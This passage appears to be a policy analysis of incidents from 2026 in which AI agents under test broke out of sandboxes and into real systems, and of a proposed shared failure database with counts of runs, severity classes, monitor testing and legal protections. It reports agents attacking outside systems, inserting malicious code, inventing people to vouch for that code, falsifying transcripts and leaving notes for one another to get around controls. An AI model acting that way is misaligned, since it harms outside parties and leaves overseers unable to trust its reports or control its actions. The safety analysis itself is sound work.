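Public databases have the opposite problem of listing one event several times. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. One entry for Meta's case mentions changes to the other company's system (OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026)). A second reports no damage (OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026)). A third merges the case with OpenAI's and Anthropic's (OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026)). Counting entries would give three incidents for Meta and two different severities.

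Companies' own totals vary even more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. No court has tested this, but if it is true, the public record holds about a third of the incidents OpenAI recognised. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The two figures are compatible because nobody has agreed on what counts as an incident.

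### What 122 runs can show

AISI's report is the easiest to turn into a failure rate, because it gives the number of runs as well as the number of failures. AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, in 122 runs in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

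Ten of 122 runs is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14%. AISI also gives the number of runs for the two models involved. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
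| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–14% |

From these figures, an evaluator planning ten more runs of Mythos 5 under the same conditions should expect about two with unsanctioned actions, and would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one. This could not be estimated from the count of 19 actions alone, or from the overall 8% rate, which combines one model that often took such actions with five that never did.

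The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real. If the two models were equally likely to stray, a gap this large in this direction would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But the calculation assumes independent runs, and AISI found that one agent had left public instructions and accounts that later agents reused. GPT-5.6 Sol's one failure was among the affected runs. According to OpenAI, it used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. The true intervals are therefore wider than the table shows, and Mythos 5's failures may have contributed to Sol's.

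The 8% says very little about ordinary use. If a company's customers ran a million agent tasks a day and 8% involved such actions, there would be about 80,000 of them daily, and people would have noticed. Several features of the test pushed the rate up:

- AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.
- The task was to break into something, so the agents were already looking for weaknesses.
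- It was a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had no solution within the rules.
- The agents had open internet access, with no specific instruction against using it on real people.

AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

The rate varies widely even among cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was about 1,900 times higher. Mythos 5 took part in both sets of tests, and most of the difference probably comes from the test conditions and what each organisation counted.

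Anthropic chose runs in which its models "could have obtained internet access", but the connection may have been open in only a small fraction of them, which would make the rate per run with an open connection much higher. Anthropic also counted only runs in which a model got into a real system, while AISI counted attempts. By Anthropic's rule, AISI's ten runs might shrink to one or none, since the worst attacks in them failed. In the closest case to a success in Willison's excerpts from AISI's technical paper, a suspicious outsider tested the malicious code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly reach.

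As in OREDA, each record would have to describe the conditions, including at least whether the filters were on, whether the agent could reach the internet and what kind of task it had. Without those fields, combining the two sets of runs would give a rate of 16 in 141,128, or about 0.01%, which isn't accurate for either set.

### One contractor, four developers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used the contractor Irregular, and in each case an agent in one of Irregular's tests got into a real system. Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the public disclosures after Anthropic's are about the same underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. Irregular had made up a company name for one test without realising that a real website had the same name. Because the internet connection was open, some agents attacked the real site.

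Irregular is right that the cases share a cause, but they involved four developers' models and more than one failure. Anthropic reported three victims from three different test scenarios, and the matching name explains only one of them. Google also reported three victims, and OpenAI and Meta reported one each, for a total of at most eight. Some are probably the same organisation, since Irregular connects several customers with the same site. The published accounts don't name the victims, so outsiders can only tell that there were between three and eight. The manager of a shared database could receive the names in confidence and remove duplicates before anonymising the records.

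Irregular also reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Because one contractor ran the tests for several developers, it could count runs and failures the same way for all of them, much as the relief valve workshop did for Chevron and Air Products. The rate would be useful only if Irregular gave the number of runs for each model, and its customers might object to that.

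### From event to disclosure

The table shows how long each case took to become public. Willison's blog is the source for the dates in the last two rows.

| Case | Happened | Developer or tester learned of it | Made public | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | 8 days after it ended |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 5 August | About a week |
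| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| OpenAI in Irregular's test | Not given | 29 July | 4 August | Unknown |
| Meta | Not given | Not given | 5 August | Unknown |
| Google | May | July | 18 September | About four months |
| OpenAI and Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia | From 12 May | Not given | By 7 October | Nearly five months |

The long delays have different causes. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incidents and then published within a week. Google knew in July and kept quiet for at least seven weeks, until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it found that the company was real. That would justify a lower severity grade but not leaving the event out, because a database that omits harmless break-ins can't show how often break-ins are harmless.

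Late discovery also makes recent counts too low. A count of April and May break-ins made at the end of June would have included none of the cases in the table. American counts of blowout preventer failures have the same problem to a lesser degree.

A shared database might have caught some of these incidents earlier. The best evidence is what happened after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Anthropic began searching its old runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's models. The fault had gone unnoticed since at least April, but news of a different failure at a competitor led to its discovery in under a week.

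That news could have come sooner. According to OpenAI, its agents were leaving each other notes by 12 May, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in shared software to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time. If OpenAI had added a record to a shared database then, Anthropic might have started its search eight weeks earlier. An earlier search might have got the connection closed before later tests used it, though it would have come too late to prevent the April incidents and perhaps Google's in May.

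The weak point in this argument is that OpenAI's own managers didn't have the information. On 27 June an alert led responders to the test in which agents were communicating through the shared software, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' activity knocked out the software on 4 July. OpenAI then fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. The incident response leaders did not yet understand how significant the messages were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

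A shared database can't include incidents that its members haven't recognised. But if a member had been required to file a record whenever an agent reached the internet from a closed sandbox, someone there would have been responsible for finding out what the alert of 27 June meant. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst. METR's Frontier Risk Report describes dozens more, across all the major AI companies.

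### Which events the laws would catch

Three laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its code of practice, which developers may sign to show compliance, sets deadlines for incident reports.

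| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; or certain kinds of deception by a model | Close to California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
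| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Number of runs required | No | No | No |

None of the 2026 cases in the first table killed or injured anyone, and none came near California's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The only clause that might still apply is the one on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

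The Hugging Face attack might qualify. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts (records of what each agent did) it examined, though only on a small scale. ExploitGym tests hacking skill, so the exception for tests of deception probably doesn't apply. But OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the falsified transcripts made a catastrophe more likely, and it could reasonably have decided that they didn't.

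Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's cases would almost certainly fall outside the clause, because the models attacked outsiders and did not deceive their developers. The agents in AISI's test deceived strangers on the internet, and AISI is a government institute, not a developer. New York's definition would probably cover the same single case. Its shorter deadline would make little difference, since OpenAI published its announcement a day after making the connection.

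The European rules may reach further. The code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Hugging Face attack looks like one. The duty may not cover an internal research model that OpenAI never sold, since the Act regulates models on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part, but with reduced safeguards. Google's three break-ins would count only if officials treated them as serious, and Google said they caused no harm. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so only the Act's vaguer wording applies to it.

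The thresholds thus exclude most of these events, so no reporting deadline applies to them. They suit laws meant to warn officials of disasters, but an analyst needs records of near misses to estimate the chance of a disaster. California's own lawsuit is consistent with this, since the claims IBTimes UK lists are public nuisance and unfair competition, not failure to report under SB 53.

None of the three laws would produce a failure rate either. From 2027, California's emergency office will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents it receives. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Neither kind of summary has to include a count of runs. Drilling companies report their activity to the American government every week, but no government agency receives a weekly count of agent runs. Even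 a complete list of AI incidents therefore couldn't be turned into a failure rate unless developers supplied that count.

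## A shared failure database for AI developers: design and objections

Most plans for sharing AI failures would collect incident reports without counting the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they would not produce failure rates. OREDA's rules could fix this, though several would have to change for AI.

### Proposals for sharing AI incidents

The most detailed industry plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft that companies including Cisco, Nvidia and Hugging Face opened for comment in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an exchange that would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for safeguards that keep failing and publish advice. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists some of the rules. Members would have to report when an AI system gets into somebody else's system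 without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would file a first report within four business days and keep the agent's prompts, tool calls and permissions as evidence.

More than 120 organisations belong to the alliance behind SAFE. In August OpenAI and Anthropic did not, as Cybersecurity Dive pointed out.

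Other proposals rely on governments. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto (2025) asked Congress for a voluntary national hub. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. According to the brief, California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Its seven recommendations include independent investigations and rules on what data developers must keep, but none of them calls for a count of runs.

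The nearest thing to a failure rate comes from insurance. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, urge insurers to build a shared incident database from public reports and their policyholders' data. They also plot an "incident-to-usage ratio", which divides an index of AI incidents by an index of AI use. The ratio can show whether incidents are growing faster than use, but it does not give the chance that a run will fail. It could also rise because journalists had become more interested in AI.

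*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives more detail on each case. It sorts 487 records by the AI system's role, separating the 380 in which an agent itself acted from others, such as those in which a person acted on the system's output. But the registry collects disclosures, so it too has no count of runs.

Good arguments for sharing have not been enough so far. The founders of the AI Incident Database hoped that companies and governments would build a network of incident collections around it. Eight years later, according to a note on its website, this has not happened as planned.

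### One event, three records

Suppose an AI agent is asked to fix a bug in one code repository. It finds a password left in a log file and uses it to open a second repository and copy a file. Another AI model, which monitors the agent's actions, raises an alert 40 minutes later.

A database built like OREDA would need at least three equipment classes: agents, test environments and monitors. A unit in the agent class would be a model version together with its harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. The same model in a new harness would be a new unit, because different tools and permissions allow different failures.

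An agent's inventory record would list its tools, its permissions and the test conditions, such as filters and internet access. Developers can't fill in such a record from public databases because, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), these lack activity logs, system details and information about tools.

The event itself would produce three failure records with a common event number:

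| Item | Failure mode | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Acted outside its authorised scope | The second repository was not on the task's list |
| Test environment | Left a credential readable | The agent could open the log file |
| Monitor | Alerted late | The alert took 40 minutes and the agreed limit was 5 |

The right-hand column follows PERD's rule that staff enter facts and software assigns the failure mode. SAFE's draft has a similar principle, that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". So two members could file the same record even if they disagreed about why an agent opened the second repository.

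The monitor's failure modes would include failing to alert when it should, like a safety valve that does not close on command, and raising a false alarm, like the broken sensor that stopped compressor A.

Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, points out that such failures often have no patch. A software flaw can usually be fixed, and after that its past frequency matters little. But if the fault is a tendency in the model, the people who run the agent need to know how often it will occur.

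### Severity

OREDA's three severity classes could work for agents if staying within set limits counted as part of an agent's function:

| Class | Meaning for an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | It acted outside its limits and carried on despite evidence that it had left them | Opus 4.7 continued after signs that its target was real |
| Degraded | It acted outside its limits and stopped when it found out | Google says Gemini did this in all three of its cases |
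| Incipient | It looked for a way past its limits but did not use one | An agent searches for passwords that its task does not need |

As in OREDA, a separate field would record the harm, so the agent in AISI's worst case would probably get a critical grade even though a human maintainer rejected its malicious code.

Incipient failures would cause the most trouble, because a developer that reads its transcripts carefully would record more of them and look worse. PERD's rule that members state what they record, and from what date, would help too.

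### Counting runs, hours and tool calls

Agent runs vary in length much more than pump hours do. Suppose one developer makes 10,000 runs of 20 tool calls and another makes 100 runs of 2,000 calls, and each has two failures. The second developer's failure rate is a hundred times higher per run, but both developers have the same rate per tool call, one in 100,000.

Neither unit is always right. Irregular reported that its incidents usually came after hundreds of steps, so a tool call late in a run may be riskier than an early one. A pool could record runs, hours and tool calls, as OREDA records both running hours and starts, and let the analyst choose which to use.

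This should take little extra work, because the harness already logs what the agent does. A vice president at Nvidia told Axios that he thinks of the harness as the flight recorder. Like a flight recorder, it also records uneventful runs, so its logs could supply the missing exposure data. Where exact counts are too sensitive to share, developers could report ranges.

Monitors need a different unit of exposure, the number of times a monitor should have raised an alert. Nobody knows that number, because some of those occasions went unnoticed. Oil companies solve the same problem by testing valves that normally stand idle. Developers could plant harmless but forbidden actions in ordinary runs and count how many the monitor catches.

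### Quotas, late fees and deposits

OREDA sets a minimum volume of data, which Total met by choosing equipment whose records were easy to collect. An AI developer could meet a volume quota even more easily, by sending millions of short, harmless runs. The quota should therefore require a full count of runs in each class the developer reports on and a check of transcripts that the pool's manager picks at random.

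The random check would also catch failures that the developer's own monitors missed. Suppose the developer makes a million runs and its monitors flag 20. A reviewer reads 3,000 of the unflagged runs and finds one failure. That suggests about 330 missed failures, although the 90% range from sampling error alone is roughly 17 to 1,600. Without the check, the pool would have recorded only 20 failures. In the booster-pump data, leaving out the worst site cut one estimate by more than half, so an error of this size would matter.

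A fee for joining late would work less well for AI than for oil. OREDA's newcomers pay for records that are useful for decades, while an AI archive may lose most of its value in a year or two, so a company would lose little by waiting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a kind of bond instead, which developers would pay before joining and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. This would give members a reason to keep reporting after the first few months. The largest developers could afford to forfeit almost any deposit, though, so losing access to the data would probably remain the stronger penalty.

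### The manager and the readers

SAFE's supporters compare it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots send confidential reports of near misses. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina describes using the system after he flew into restricted airspace. Another radio call had blocked part of an instruction, and he believed he had clearance. He reported the incident to NASA, which runs the system and has no power to punish pilots. Reporting promptly gave him limited immunity from the aviation regulator.

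Accascina objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. The participating organisations would run it, with governments as "non-controlling observers". *Beyond Training* (2026) also argues for separating operators, regulators and investigators, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

OREDA does without a public body because its members trust a contractor. AI developers could do the same, but outsiders would have more reason to distrust the result, because AI failures can harm people who have nothing to do with the industry. A university or a standards institute might be acceptable to both developers and outsiders. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors could check that each company's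 run counts are accurate, but someone else would still have to combine the counts.

Access could follow OREDA's tiers, with less detail for members:

| Who | What they could see | What they would give |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Rates by class, the spread between members and their own position | Run counts, failure records, sampled transcripts for the manager and a fee |
| Business users | Rates for the kind of agent and task they use | Their own failures and run counts |
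| Researchers and insurers | Anonymised event records after a delay | A confidentiality agreement |
| The public | Yearly rates and lessons | Nothing |

Developers would not get the full search that OREDA offers, because with five or six contributors they could soon tell whose records they were reading. SPARTA's wind farm owners accept the same restriction. Under Accascina's rule for the bottom row, reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions.

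### What the records could estimate

Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate each step of an AI risk model. Counts from a shared failure database could replace some of those estimates.

| Quantity | Records it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run leaves its authorised scope | Failures and runs, by class and conditions | Members miss some failures |
| Chance that a monitor misses it | Planted tests and sampled transcripts | Planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones |
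| Time to detection | Times of the event and the alert | Failures that nobody has found yet have no detection time |
| Chance that a test environment has an unintended way out | Environments checked and faults found | Members may check only the suspicious ones |
| Chance that a failure spreads between agents | Agents in contact and agents involved | Very few such events |

Early reports can understate detection time because they leave out failures that nobody has found yet. Suppose ten failures happen in June, and staff find seven within a day and the other three in September. A report written in July would put the average delay at less than a day. The manager would have to revise old figures for months, as BTS does for blowout preventers.

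Other parts of a risk model would still depend on judgement:

- The damage from a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.
- The behaviour of a future model that can do things no present model can.
- Failures that an agent has hidden from the logs and from every reviewer.
- How often criminals will try to misuse a model, since they change their methods when defences improve.

### The rule of three

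A clean record does put an upper limit on how likely a catastrophe is. If each run has a small chance p of causing one, the chance of seeing none in n runs is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n runs without a catastrophe, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. This assumes the runs are independent and alike.

After a million clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. Lowering that bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion clean runs. An industry that made a million runs a day would need more than eight years, and the models at the end would have little in common with those at the start.

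If the industry makes n runs this year without a catastrophe and n more next year, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the expected number of catastrophes next year of n × 3/n, or three, however large n is. A year without a catastrophe therefore can't, by itself, show that the next year will be safe.

Pooling data helps each member put a tighter limit on its own failure rate. A company that records no events in a year can only rule out a rate above three a year at its current volume. If ten companies of the same size all recorded none, and their systems were alike, each could rule out a rate above 0.3 a year.

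Near misses tighten the limit further, because they let the analyst estimate each step toward serious harm separately. Suppose a company makes a million runs a year and the pooled records show that one run in 20,000 escapes its scope. That gives 50 escapes a year, of which monitors miss a tenth, or 5. The pool has records of 50 earlier escapes, and none caused serious harm, so the chance of serious harm per escape is below about 6%. The company should therefore expect fewer than 0.3 seriously harmful missed escapes a year, or about one every three years. The true figure may be a hundred times lower, but the data can't show that. It may also be higher, because an escape that a monitor misses has longer to do damage than the ones on record.

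### Data on what companies sell

OREDA's members share data on equipment they buy, so a bad record often reflects on the maker. AI developers would be sharing data on products they sell, so a developer with a high escape rate could lose customers to rivals in the same pool. AI developers would be in the position of OREDA's equipment makers, who receive feedback from the pool but do not supply its data. None of the pools in the other industries seems to have relied on makers to report most of their own products' failures.

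The difference is not complete, since developers also run their own agents for testing and office work, and an escape there harms them as it would any other operator. But how much it matters depends on what goes into the pool:

| | Shared inputs | Buyers' pool | Developers' own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Developers | Businesses that use AI models | Developers, through a third party |
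| What fails | Test environments, contractors' work, shared software | Models from a few suppliers | The developers' own products |
| Reason to join | A fault at one member may exist at another | Choosing a supplier and getting insurance | Weak, unless law or insurers require it |
| Main gap | Nothing about the models | Nothing about internal tests | Companies may withhold their worst data |

A pool of data on shared inputs would most resemble OREDA. Irregular's open internet connection showed that one contractor's fault can affect several developers. Suppose four developers each check 50 test environments and find two with an unintended way out. Each would estimate a fault rate of 4%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 14%. Together they would have 8 in 200, which gives the same estimate but a narrower interval of about 2% to 8%. They could also see whether the faults came from one contractor.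 The contractor would dislike this, as some equipment makers might dislike OREDA, but it sells to every member of the pool and could hardly refuse them all.

In a buyers' pool, as in OREDA, customers would share data on their suppliers' products. Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers' models account for over 80% of deployments, so many businesses use the same few products. If 40 businesses each made 50,000 runs a month with a failure rate of one in 25,000, each would see about two failures a month and the pool about 80. Eighty failures are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%.

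Businesses also notice problems that monitoring software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one study of cloud services for generative AI, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest.

Insurers could run this pool, since a company that wants a claim paid has to describe what happened. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled medical malpractice claims to make practice safer and helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths. Claims alone would leave out the runs that led to no claim, so insurers would also need their customers' usage figures, which Trout and colleagues suggest getting from the model suppliers.

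A pool of failure data on developers' own models would be the most useful for estimating severe risks, because developers run their newest models internally, sometimes with the filters off, months before release. Developers also have the least reason to contribute to it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that a company could harm its reputation by reporting incidents with its agents, and suggests confidential reporting as a partial remedy. Each developer could send its figures to the third party and get back only its position in the group. Even so, the company with the worst record would gain least, and would probably join only if a regulator or an insurer insisted.

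### Models last months, not decades

The most serious technical objection is that the data would go out of date almost at once. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months, and argue that models based on past losses will always lag behind.

Model turnover matters less for common failures, because AI systems produce data quickly. The buyers' pool would get its 80 failures in a month, whereas oil companies can wait years for a handful of valve failures. Test environments, monitors and staff procedures also change more slowly than models do.

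Data from old models can help estimate the failure rate of a new one if the analyst treats each version as OREDA treats a site. Suppose five models each made 100,000 runs and had 8, 3, 12, 2 and 5 escapes. OREDA's estimator gives a mean of 6 escapes per 100,000 runs, and a 90% range for a new model of about 2 to 12. This prior has the same weight as about 57,000 runs. If the new model then made 20,000 runs without an escape, the estimate would fall to about 4.4 per 100,000. The rule of three, which uses only the new model's runs, would give an upper limit of 15 per 100,000.

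But the estimator ignores the order of the models. If the counts had come in the order 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, the estimator would still give a mean of 6, though most people would expect the next model to have a count above 12. A pool for AI would need dated records and a method that allows for a trend. With only five points, nobody could be sure whether the trend would continue.

### Few firms inside, many systems outside

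There are few leading AI developers, so anonymity is hard to keep and a single refusal leaves a large gap in the data. But only a few companies have to agree, and OREDA was still running in June 2026 with five members. The small number is less of a problem for the statistics, because the estimator can treat each combination of model and environment as a separate site, and one developer may have dozens.

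Coverage is the harder problem. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point to agents that run on models anyone can download. By early 2026 developers of agent tools had released hundreds of thousands of such agents, and researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer sees those runs, so none can count them. A buyers' pool could include some of the businesses that use such models, but criminals will not contribute.

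### Disagreement over definitions

Sidhu and colleagues find that some definitions of an AI incident include near misses, while others, such as the EU's, cover only actual harm. They also list as unsolved whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, but developers wouldn't have to choose if their shared database recorded both events and agents.

People and machines apply the same definitions differently. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) used two AI models to label the same incidents on several points. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.65 on the agent's decision to 0.88 on who the adversary was. If the right answer were yes in half the cases, a kappa of 0.65 would mean the models agreed about 82% of the time. A third model settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. Relying on published accounts makes this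 worse, because headlines can be wrong. One attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed it to human error.

Only the members of a pool need to agree on how to record failures. OREDA began with an internal guideline and miscoded many records in its early years, but the data were still useful.

### Behaviour in tests and in real use

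Unlike a valve, a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. It may behave better than usual, or it may take more risks because it thinks the situation isn't real, as Mythos 5 may have done.

The inventory record would show whether a run was a test, so analysts could at least use the pool to compare failure rates in tests and in real use. Suppose earlier models left their scope in 20 of 100,000 test runs and 5 of 100,000 runs in real use. If a new model did so in 8 of 100,000 test runs, an analyst might expect about 2 in 100,000 in real use. This correction works only if the ratio is similar across models, which analysts could check for past models but not for a new one. It would also miss a model that behaves well whenever it detects logging, because every run in the pool is logged.

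### Failures with one cause

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not fail independently, and safeguards can fail together too. Suppose a developer uses two monitors, each of which misses 10% of forbidden actions. If the monitors fail independently, only 1% of forbidden actions get past both. If a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a weakness the monitors share, perhaps because they run on the same model, about 2.6% get past both.

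A developer that sees two monitors fail together once or twice can't tell a pattern from bad luck. By pooling their records, several developers that use the same supplier's model for monitoring could estimate the fraction of failures that are shared and see whether monitors from different suppliers fail together less often. The database would therefore record the supplier of every component, although that would also make contributors easier to recognise.

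### Reports as evidence in court

A company lawyer could reasonably object to writing a detailed account of a failure and sending it to a third party. California has sued OpenAI over its agents, and the number of incidents OpenAI disclosed is part of the case. SAFE's draft gives its members no legal protection for what they report, according to Axios. The Frontier Model Forum says companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can oblige them to report to a regulator.

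Congress could protect the copy of a company's data held in the pool, as it does for SafeOCS, and leave the company's own logs open to the courts. Someone harmed by an agent would then have the same evidence as if the pool did not exist, and the company would be no worse off for contributing. This protection would be narrower than the immunity pilots get, which covers the violation itself. One reader of Accascina's article thought lawmakers would be unwilling to offer AI companies that immunity after the escapes of 2026.

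GovAI recommends trying safe harbours on a small scale first. That seems wise, since drilling companies left many stack pulls unreported even when their reports were confidential.
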